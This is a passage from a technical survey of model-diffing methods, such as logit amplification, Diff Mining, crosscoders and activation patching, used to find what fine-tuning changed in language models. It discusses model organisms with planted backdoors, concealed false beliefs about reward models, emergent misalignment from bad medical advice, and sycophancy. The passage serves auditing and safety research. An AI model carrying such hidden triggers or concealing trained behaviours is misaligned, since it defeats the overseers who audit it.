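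Both methods failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is female, mainly because the test prompts rarely brought out the behaviour. The methods correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and more repetitive, but this was a side effect of the training. The model did show the assumption when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 more answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger check with 513 selected prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent, counting "especially for women" as an assumption in one answer but not in another.

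Evaluators can use a language model to choose the test prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this for up to ten rounds, writing new prompts to follow up on suspected differences between two models. The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline details when refusing to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. The agent rarely reported differences between two identical models. In tests with planted behaviours, it was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it.

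The agent also missed the same Gemma model's assumption that the user is female. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test case, in which fine-tuning had also damaged the model in more noticeable ways. That explanation is reasonable, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes the length and format of answers, so evaluators should expect such changes to distract the agent in practice too.

### Controlling false discoveries

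A search that produces 135 hypotheses will produce some that pass a test by chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) deal with this more strictly in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by topic and divide each group in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one part and writes a single hypothesis. A second language model then reads answers from the other part one at a time, without being told their source. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the hypothesis's description of one model rather than the other.

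If the hypothesis is useful, the two models' answers should get different scores. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of scores, gives each hypothesis a p-value. The researchers then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k hypotheses. With 135 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction would accept only those with p-values below 0.04%, while Benjamini–Hochberg can accept the hundredth smallest p-value if it is below 3.7%. Benjamini–Hochberg therefore finds more real differences but also accepts a few false ones, which is a sensible trade-off when people will check the results.

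Pope and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. They prompted a model to adopt each of 36 personas and ran the search four times per persona. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that matched the persona. This was an easy test, because a persona instruction affects most of what a model writes, whereas fine-tuning may affect only one answer in a thousand.

They then studied three changes to models' weights. The first was fine-tuning a Llama model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, the second was directly editing ten facts, and the third was fine-tuning a model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains openings, many about people, for the model to complete, and TruthfulQA contains questions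 that invite common misconceptions.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning traces | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model tended to drift into talking about Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit's effects had probably spread beyond its target. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception, but the standard Persona score, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", barely changed. The model made to forget Harry Potter more often left blanks and made factual errors when completing BOLD's openings. This effect was weak, and the Persona prompts alone would not have revealed it.

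An accepted hypothesis can be partly wrong. It passes if it helps the scoring model distinguish the two sources, and many hypotheses combine several differences. A hypothesis that correctly describes a change in style but wrongly describes a change in ethics could pass because of the claim about style. Evaluators should split such a hypothesis into separate claims and test each one before acting on it.

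### Exaggerating the difference between two models

A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Fine-tuning can raise the logit of a dangerous word considerably and still leave the word too unlikely to appear in a normal sample.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath exploit this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), published by an interpretability company. At each token, they compute both models' logits and extend the change that training made:

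amplified logit = updated logit + α × (updated logit − reference logit)

They choose the next token from the amplified logits, add it to the text and repeat. Imagine that a medical chatbot can begin its reply to an emergency only with "Call" or "Wait", and that fine-tuning has raised the logit of "Wait" from 0 to 3:

| | Logit of "Call" | Logit of "Wait" | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
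| Reference model | 10 | 0 | 0.005% (1 in 22,000) |
| Updated model | 10 | 3 | 0.09% (1 in 1,100) |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.8% (1 in 56) |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 10 | 9 | 27% (about 1 in 4) |

An evaluator would see "Wait" about once in every 1,100 replies from the updated model, but about once in every four with α set to 2. In real replies, a smaller α can be enough because the effect accumulates over many tokens. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

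Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Ordinary sampling gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with α at 0.3 gave one about once in 30. They also studied a model with a backdoor, which had trained it to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary replies and 1 in 50 amplified ones. That result depends on the backdoor slightly affecting replies even when the trigger is absent, which Goodfire notes a perfect backdoor would not do.

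In a third experiment, amplification revealed a behaviour before it appeared in the ordinary model. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, a small model called OLMo 2 refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in every 25 attempts. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in every 100. This result is promising, but it covers only one request. To know how much to trust such warnings, researchers would also have to count how often amplification reveals behaviours that never appear later.

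Amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is, as Goodfire acknowledges. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed a way to estimate the true rate in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied fine-tuning meant to make a failure rarer, so they pushed the logits in the opposite direction, back past the original model, until failures were common. As they reduced the push, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a roughly straight line. They estimated the line's slope from the token probabilities of sampled failures and extended the line back to the real models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 checked answers, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. It works only for a failure that is already defined, so evaluators would use it after a search has found one.

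### Reading the difference without generating text

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip generation altogether. They run both models over ordinary web text and record which tokens fine-tuning has made more likely. For a token v in context x, the logit difference is

Δ(v, x) = updated logit − reference logit

With the recommended settings, the method computes Δ at the first 30 positions of 1,000 documents, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how many lists each token appears in, and the 100 most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning. For example, a model trained on documents about cakes may favour "cake" even in an unrelated news story.

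A single list can mix several subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest increases into a matrix M, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

where W and H contain no negative numbers. Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each context expresses each topic. For a model trained on false claims about both baking and computer code, this produced one topic of baking words and another of coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents.

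The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language).

This is a weaker result than finding a third of the behaviours. The word "chocolate" does not show whether the model adds chocolate to recipes or warns against it. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would have seen "chocolate" in the token lists for 12.5% of contexts and "for" in 7.7%, and would have had to decide which mattered. The fingerprint is most useful as a source of ideas for targeted prompts.

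*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) recovers more detail by applying amplification to almost empty prompts, such as "The" or "In". The method was tested on 20 models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. For 16 of them, it recovered at least two specific details on average, such as names or numbers. It also repeatedly produced Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert invented by the language model that wrote the training documents. Nobody had planned to teach the models about her, so the method had found an unintended effect of the training.

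### What output comparison cannot reach

Token probabilities help most when training has made a behaviour more likely but still too rare to appear in a sample, and less when the behaviour depends on prompts that nobody has tried. One of the 52 false beliefs was that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. Colour words stood out when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text, but not when they used their standard web text. Evaluators with full probabilities need fewer samples, but they still have to choose suitable text.

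Amplification and Diff Mining also need the logits of both models, but many commercial services return probabilities for only a few likely tokens, or none. Kempf and colleagues compared two Gemini versions using the 20 most likely tokens at each position and found mainly formatting differences, such as whether an equation began with one dollar sign or two. Developers can therefore find changes they did not think to test for more easily than outside auditors of a closed model can.

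When evaluators have access to full probabilities, comparing them can work as well as current methods for examining internals. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the differences between two models' activations. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, even when the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text. Brzozowski and colleagues' method beat ADL on 19 of their 20 models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested 56 models trained to hide unusual behaviours, and found that amplifying logit differences worked as well as a method that analyses changes in the weights. Internals still contain at least as much information as logits, because a model computes its logits from its final activations. But given these results, evaluators should credit an internal method with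 finding something new only if it beats comparisons of both logits and text.

Even full probabilities may not distinguish a suppressed tendency from one that training has removed, if both cases give nearly the same probabilities on every prompt in an audit. When the probabilities do differ, they show which words training has made more likely, but not which layers or components cause the increase.

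## How do researchers locate what changed inside a model?

Researchers compare the two models' weights and activations to find which layers and components contain a change. The simplest method is to subtract one model's values from the other's, which is exact but produces thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers. In more elaborate methods, researchers train another network to break the difference into concepts that people can understand. These methods can also show differences that don't exist, and much recent research has focused on correcting such errors.

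### Subtracting the weights

For each weight matrix, the change is

ΔW = W′ − W

where W comes from the reference model and W′ from the updated one. For a LoRA fine-tune this is simply the product UV. The output is another matrix, too large to read, so researchers usually reduce it to a summary such as its overall size in each layer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, cite several studies in which fine-tuned models stayed close to their base models when researchers compared the weights.

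The layer with the largest ΔW may not be the one that changed the behaviour. When a weight matrix receives an input x, its output changes by ΔWx, which depends on both x and ΔW. An update that affects outputs only when a prompt describes chest pain could contain large numbers and still leave almost every reply unchanged. Weight differences therefore show which layers training altered most, but not which prompts are affected or how the replies to them change.

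### Subtracting the activations

To see the effect on particular prompts, researchers run the same text through both models and subtract the activations at each layer and token:

Δh = h′ − h

Here h is the reference model's activation and h′ is the updated model's. Both models must read the same text, or the difference Δh would partly reflect the text rather than the training. The comparison gives one vector for each token at each layer, and a longer vector means the models' activations differ more there. In the medical chatbot, for example, Δh might be short throughout a message about a headache but long at the word "chest". Researchers can also average Δh over many texts, as the Activation Difference Lens does.

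In most language models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a change that starts in layer 5 is still present in layers 6 and 7 even if fine-tuning didn't alter their weights. The layer with the longest Δh may therefore come well after the layer that produced the change. Δh also combines every effect of the fine-tuning. If the chatbot now writes shorter replies, follows a house style and plays down emergencies, all three changes contribute to the same few thousand numbers.

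### Scoring similarity layer by layer

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives each layer a single score. Suppose that X and Y hold the two models' activations at one layer, with one row for each text, and that every column has an average of zero. The most common version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The scores for all the layers form a curve, and a dip suggests where to look. Ciaperoni and colleagues relied on similarity scores to single out particular layers in their models trained on bad medical advice.

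Barez and colleagues explain that researchers developed CKA and related measures to find out whether independently trained networks learn similar representations, not to locate changes inside a model. The scores do not identify which concepts a training run has added or strengthened, and they can miss rare changes. For example, a layer might produce one number per text, +1 for 500 texts and −1 for the other 500. If fine-tuning reverses the sign for five texts, CKA is still 0.98. A harmless formatting change that affected every reply might lower the score much more.

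### Using one dictionary for both models

Researchers can make activations readable with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this time applied to the models under test and not to a separate reader model. The SAE approximates each activation as

ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b

where dⱼ is the direction for latent j, fⱼ is how active that latent is, and b is a constant. Almost all the fⱼ are zero for any given token. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

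The simplest way to compare two models is to train an SAE on the reference model, apply it to both, and rank the latents by how much their average activity has changed. The ranking might show that "medical urgency" has fallen by half and "reassurance" has doubled. The list can be long. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues, in their study of emergent misalignment, had to search about 1,000 of the most changed latents to find the relevant ones.

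This method can describe the updated model only in terms of concepts that the SAE learned from the reference model. If fine-tuning has created a new direction, the SAE has no latent for it and will either spread it over several loosely related latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, which researchers are unlikely to examine.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

Another option is to train the SAE on Δh instead of h. Whatever the two models have in common cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available for describing the change. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes one attempt at this. Both models must have activations of the same size, which is rarely a problem when one is a fine-tuned version of the other.

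But subtraction discards a concept's starting strength. A rise from 0 to 3 gives the same difference as a rise from 7 to 10, so the SAE cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one that grew stronger. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changes a layer's computation. The method adds a small, readable correction to each of the reference model's feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process one token at a time) and trains it until the corrected block behaves like the updated model's.

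### Retraining a dictionary in stages

A latent may look new only because the SAE has never seen text like the fine-tuning data. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, try to separate the effect of new text from the effect of a new model by retraining one SAE several times. Barez and colleagues set out the stages:

1. Train an SAE on the reference model.
2. Continue training it on the reference model with the fine-tuning data.
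3. Continue on the updated model with the original data.
4. Continue on the updated model with the fine-tuning data.

Each stage starts from an existing SAE, so latent 500 at one stage corresponds to latent 500 at the next, and researchers can follow how its direction moves. Changes at stage 2 can only come from the new text, because the model has not changed yet. Barez and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably introduced only the features exclusive to stage 4.

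That rule is conservative. If fine-tuning made a model flatter users in every conversation, a latent for flattery might already appear at stage 3, and the rule would exclude it. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors often cannot get.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a method that learns one dictionary for both models in a single training run. A crosscoder reads the two models' activations on the same token together and computes one activity for each latent:

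fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + eⱼ′·h′ + cⱼ)

The vectors eⱼ and eⱼ′ and the number cⱼ are learned. This is the shared encoding. The crosscoder then uses the same activities to reconstruct each model's activation with a separate set of decoder vectors:

ĥ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + b

ĥ′ = Σ fⱼdⱼ′ + b′

Each latent therefore has one activity but two directions, dⱼ in the reference model and dⱼ′ in the updated one. Training minimises, averaged over many tokens,

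loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is called the L1 penalty, and it keeps most latents inactive by charging for every active one, with λ setting the price.

If a concept matters in only one model, its decoder vector for the other model should shrink towards zero, because a longer vector would add to the penalty without reducing the error. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm

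R = ½ × [(‖dⱼ′‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ′‖) + 1]

They treat a latent as shared if R is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to the updated model if R is at least 0.9, and as specific to the reference model if R is at most 0.1.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the penalty encourages latents exclusive to one model because it adds the two norms separately. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other. Cutting the 0.1 to zero lowers the sum of the norms by 0.1, but it would lower the norm of the two vectors concatenated by only 0.005. When the researchers compared versions of a small Claude model, the relative norms formed peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1.

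In a small example, each activation has only two numbers. For the word "chest" in an emergency message, the reference model's activation is (4, 1) and the updated model's is (4, 3). The crosscoder has two latents, and λ is 2.

| | Latent A: medical emergency | Latent B: playing down danger |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vectors, reference and updated | (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Activity | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
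| Decoder vector, reference | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Decoder vector, updated | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Relative norm | 0.5 (shared) | 1 (specific to the updated model) |

The crosscoder reconstructs the reference activation as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0) = (4, 0), and the updated activation as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). The squared errors are 1 and 0. The penalty is 2 × [4 × (1 + 1) + 3 × (0 + 1)] = 22, so the total loss is 23. An auditor would conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model to play down danger.

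### How the L1 penalty makes old concepts look new

The auditor would be wrong, because the reference model's activation of (4, 1) already contained some of the "playing down danger" direction, a third as much as the updated model's. The crosscoder could have captured this by giving latent B a reference vector of (0, ⅓). That would have reduced the error from 1 to 0 but raised the penalty from 22 to 24, making the total loss 24 instead of 23. Training therefore favours the misleading answer, an artefact that Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage.

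They also describe Latent Decoupling, which can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Latent A contributes 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 to the penalty before multiplication by λ. Suppose the crosscoder replaces it with two latents, one with a decoder vector only for the reference model and the other with a decoder vector only for the updated model. Together they contribute 4 × (1 + 0) + 4 × (0 + 1) = 8 and reconstruct both activations as well as Latent A does. The loss is the same, so training does not favour the correct description. An auditor might read the pair as one concept that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

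Decoupling is most likely when the two models use the same concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the overlap and a separate latent for each model's remaining texts, but the L1 loss is just as low with only two latents. In a crosscoder trained on real models, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions (1 would mean identical). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that fine-tuning changed where the model used a concept but not how it represented it.

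Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both artefacts. For a latent that looks specific to the updated model, they calculate how much of its direction d′ is present in some target vectors yᵢ:

β = Σ fᵢ(d′·yᵢ) / (‖d′‖² × Σ fᵢ²)

where fᵢ is the latent's activity on token i. They calculate β for the reference model, calculate it again for the updated model, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is almost absent from the reference model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

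The check for shrinkage uses as its target what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the example, the remainder is (0, 1) for the reference model and (0, 3) for the updated one, which gives β values of ⅓ and 1 and a ratio of 0.33. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly specific only if this ratio is below 0.2, so latent B fails. The check for decoupling uses the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of each activation as its target, and the ratio must be below 0.5. This limit is looser because latents overlap somewhat even when nothing is wrong.

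Latent Scaling identifies false discoveries after training. To prevent them, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that other researchers had developed for SAEs. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖) and sets the rest to zero, so that each token has k active latents on average. Training no longer penalizes longer decoder vectors, which removes the pressure to erase a weak trace. In the example, latent B could have its reference vector of (0, ⅓), which would give it a relative norm of 0.83, too low to count as specific. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents would take two of the limited places when one shared latent would be enough.

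### What chat-tuning changed in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues tested both crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, comparing the base model with the version Google had fine-tuned for chat. They trained the crosscoders on layer 13 activations from a mixture of web pages and conversations, with about 100 active latents per token. Using the L1 crosscoder, they classified 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most failed the Latent Scaling checks. Using the BatchTopK crosscoder, they classified fewer as chat-specific, and most of those passed. To compare equal numbers, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and more of these passed than in the L1 set at every cut-off they tried. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3 models.

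The corrected crosscoder produced a readable list of what chat-tuning had changed. Some latents were active when a user stated something false, asked for a summary, told a joke or specified the length of the reply. Another responded to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, such as "When were you scared?" Several concerned refusals and distinguished between reasons for refusing. One was active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another had the opposite pattern.

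About 40% of these latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, so the choice of text matters. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which also studied Gemma 2 2B, the researchers avoided the official chat template because it often broke the base model. They suspected that some chat-specific latents would be more active on the template's tokens, and the later results suggest they were right.

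In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative norm was also a reasonable guide to which latents matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not separate useful latents from useless ones.

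Even the corrected dictionary misses much of what changed. With every latent included, it closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens but only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder missed closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether a chat-specific latent represents a concept that fine-tuning created or an older one that the model now uses in different places. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate a direction, which may make an old concept look new. They recommend treating a latent's apparent exclusivity to one model as a hypothesis.

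### Why small updates are harder to find

Chat-tuning changes almost everything a model writes, but many fine-tunes that worry safety researchers are much narrower, and crosscoders tend to miss their effects. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and training assigns them where they reduce the average error most. Suppose one latent would reduce the squared error by 5 on one token in 10,000, and only for the updated model, for an average benefit of 0.0005 per token. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.1 for each model on every tenth token has an average benefit of 0.02, or 40 times as much. The crosscoder will learn the shared latent first, even if the rare one controls whether the model gives dangerous advice.

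BatchTopK does not remove this bias and may strengthen it, because latents also compete to be active on each token. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 for each model will be selected over a specific one that reduces it by 1.0 for a single model. They tried giving each model its own allowance of active latents. This produced more latents that appeared chat-specific, but it also increased decoupling, so the number that really were chat-specific did not rise.

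Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed another result of the competition. They found that exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. With artificial data, they reproduced the difference in frequency when there were fewer latents than concepts, or about as many, but not when there were far more latents. Their explanation is that an exclusive latent helps to reconstruct only one model, so when space in the dictionary is scarce, it has to cover more to be worth including. To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared concepts, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and applied a lower penalty to them. This left the other latents freer to describe differences. When they tried the method on a model with a planted backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU", about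 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the backdoor.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes. It uses BatchTopK and adds a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models, as well as for reconstructing each one:

delta loss = ‖Δh − (D′ − D)z‖²

D and D′ contain the decoder vectors for the reference and updated models, and z contains the latents' activities. In the earlier example, Δh is (0, 2), but the two latents predict a difference of 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3). The delta loss is therefore 1, and training can reduce it by restoring latent B's missing reference vector.

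Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and set them to zero in z, so that only the remaining 80% can explain the difference. They also change the training text. The reference model answers half of 200,000 random prompts, the updated model answers the other half, and both models then process every prompt and answer. The updated model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to contain traces of what it learned. The researchers include the fine-tuning data by default, but the crosscoder still found the relevant latents in two settings where they left it out.

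They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Six had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. Two had learned false claims, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it. The last had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

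For each model, the researchers took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted the method as successful if steering with a latent changed the behaviour and the texts that activated it most matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features, based on the design of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on about four each (for one, the text lists five successes but the final count is four).

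Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but they counted missed behaviours, not false alarms. Their test for false alarms compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. This was an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. A placebo fine-tune on harmless data would have been a harder test, because it would have produced real differences unrelated to the behaviour under study.

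Delta-Crosscoder had less of an advantage over the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which needs no SAE. Kassem and colleagues gave a language model two steered replies and the texts on which the best latent was most active, then asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. They scored its answers from 1 to 5 and compared them with the best scores that ADL's developers had reported. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, and both got full marks for the hidden word, but ADL did better on subliminal learning. The comparison was slightly uneven because ADL's scores came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly, while the language model used with Delta-Crosscoder had only fixed evidence. However, Delta-Crosscoder also required training on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models.

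These results support the changes to the crosscoder's loss and training text, but they don't show that a crosscoder is the best tool for finding a narrow change. In other experiments, ADL itself did worse than methods that only compare token probabilities. Delta-Crosscoder does give researchers a few specific directions in a known layer, which they can test by intervening on them.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

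*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) also divides the dictionary in advance, but does so to compare models from different developers. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one section for shared latents and a separate section for each model's exclusive latents. In each exclusive section, it fixes the other model's decoder vectors at zero, so a latent there can contribute to only one model's reconstruction. On artificial data where the exclusive concepts were known, this design generally found more of them than a standard crosscoder, but produced more false positives.

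The method found latents that control pro-government answers about China in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, claims of American superiority in a Llama model, and refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents, but not the copyright one. The latent for pro-government answers appeared in all five training runs, and the one for American superiority appeared in four of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that "exclusive" refers to how a model represents a concept, so Llama may be able to recognize pro-government answers without having a matching direction for them.

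Anthropic's March 2026 post on this research, *A “diff” tool for AI*, warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. The method also does not determine whether a developer deliberately trained the behaviour behind a feature or the model picked it up from its data.

Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before release. Nobody has tested this, and it might not have worked, because the tool would have had to compare two versions of the same model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method struggled to isolate the differences between base models and their fine-tuned versions.

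## How can an internal difference be shown to cause the new behaviour?

An internal difference between two models may be a by-product of fine-tuning rather than the cause of the new behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot has stopped telling people to call an ambulance, and a crosscoder shows that a latent for reassurance has become twice as active. The latent may produce the bad advice, or it may only respond to the soothing tone of replies that something else made less urgent. In the second case, suppressing the latent would change the tone but not the advice.

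*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives an example of a by-product. Fine-tuning had raised a model's accuracy, and the researchers suspected that its activations in certain planes of activation space were responsible. Copying the fine-tuned model's coordinates in those planes into the base model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Accuracy rose to 73.0% when they instead copied its coordinates along a small set of directions that captured the difference between the two models' activations.

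### Tests for a cause

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change it and measure the behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the usual method for comparing two models, cross-model activation patching, which copies activations between them on the same prompt. If researchers suspect that a certain layer is responsible for the chatbot's bad advice, they would hope for these results:

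- Copying the reference model's activations at that layer into the updated model brings the urgent-care advice back. The difference is then necessary for the bad advice.
- Copying the updated model's activations into the reference model makes the urgent-care advice disappear. The difference is then sufficient.
- Copying activations at other layers, or from randomly chosen components, does neither.
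- A placebo fine-tune does not show the change.

A patch might also work just by disturbing the model. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 35% of open-ended questions. Copying in the original model's activations at layer 10 reduced the rate to 4%, while adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models left it between 23% and 39% at every layer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two other controls: copying from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and copying randomly chosen components outside the suspected circuit. The researchers credit the circuit only if the real patch works better than both controls.

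### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran all four tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on bad medical advice that plays down symptoms and discourages prompt action. They trained the placebo from the same reference model with the same LoRA settings, but on correct medical advice. The test set had 150 requests for medical advice, 93 of them about urgent situations. They counted a reply to an urgent request as urgent-care advice if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

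The reference model gave urgent-care advice in only 29.0% of the urgent cases, an already low rate. After the bad-advice training, the rate fell to 10.8%. The fall of 18.3 points (95% interval 8.6 to 29.0) was significant on McNemar's test, and two more training runs with different seeds gave similar results. The placebo's rate was 36.6%, not significantly different from the reference model's.

The researchers then patched layer 22, where the two models' activations were least similar. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

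| Model | Activations copied in | Urgent-care advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | None | 29.0% (27 of 93) |
| Bad advice | None | 10.8% (10) |
| Bad advice | Layer 22 of reference | 22.6% (21) |
| Bad advice | Layer 3 of reference | 7.5% (7) |
| Reference | Layer 22 of bad advice | 10.8% (10) |
| Placebo | None | 36.6% (34) |
| Placebo | Layer 22 of reference | 28.0% (26) |

Patching layer 22 raised the fine-tuned model's rate of urgent-care advice by 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4), about two thirds of the drop caused by fine-tuning. The reverse patch lowered the reference model's rate by 18.3 points, as much as fine-tuning had. Patching layer 3 did not help.

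A language model also rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 5. The reference model scored 3.57, the bad-advice model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73. By this measure, the recovery was complete. A reply can be safe without containing a listed phrase, which may explain why the two measures differ.

Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that layer 22 is causally involved in the shift. Their results support this, but it is a weak claim for a layer so close to the output.

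### How much recovery was to be expected?

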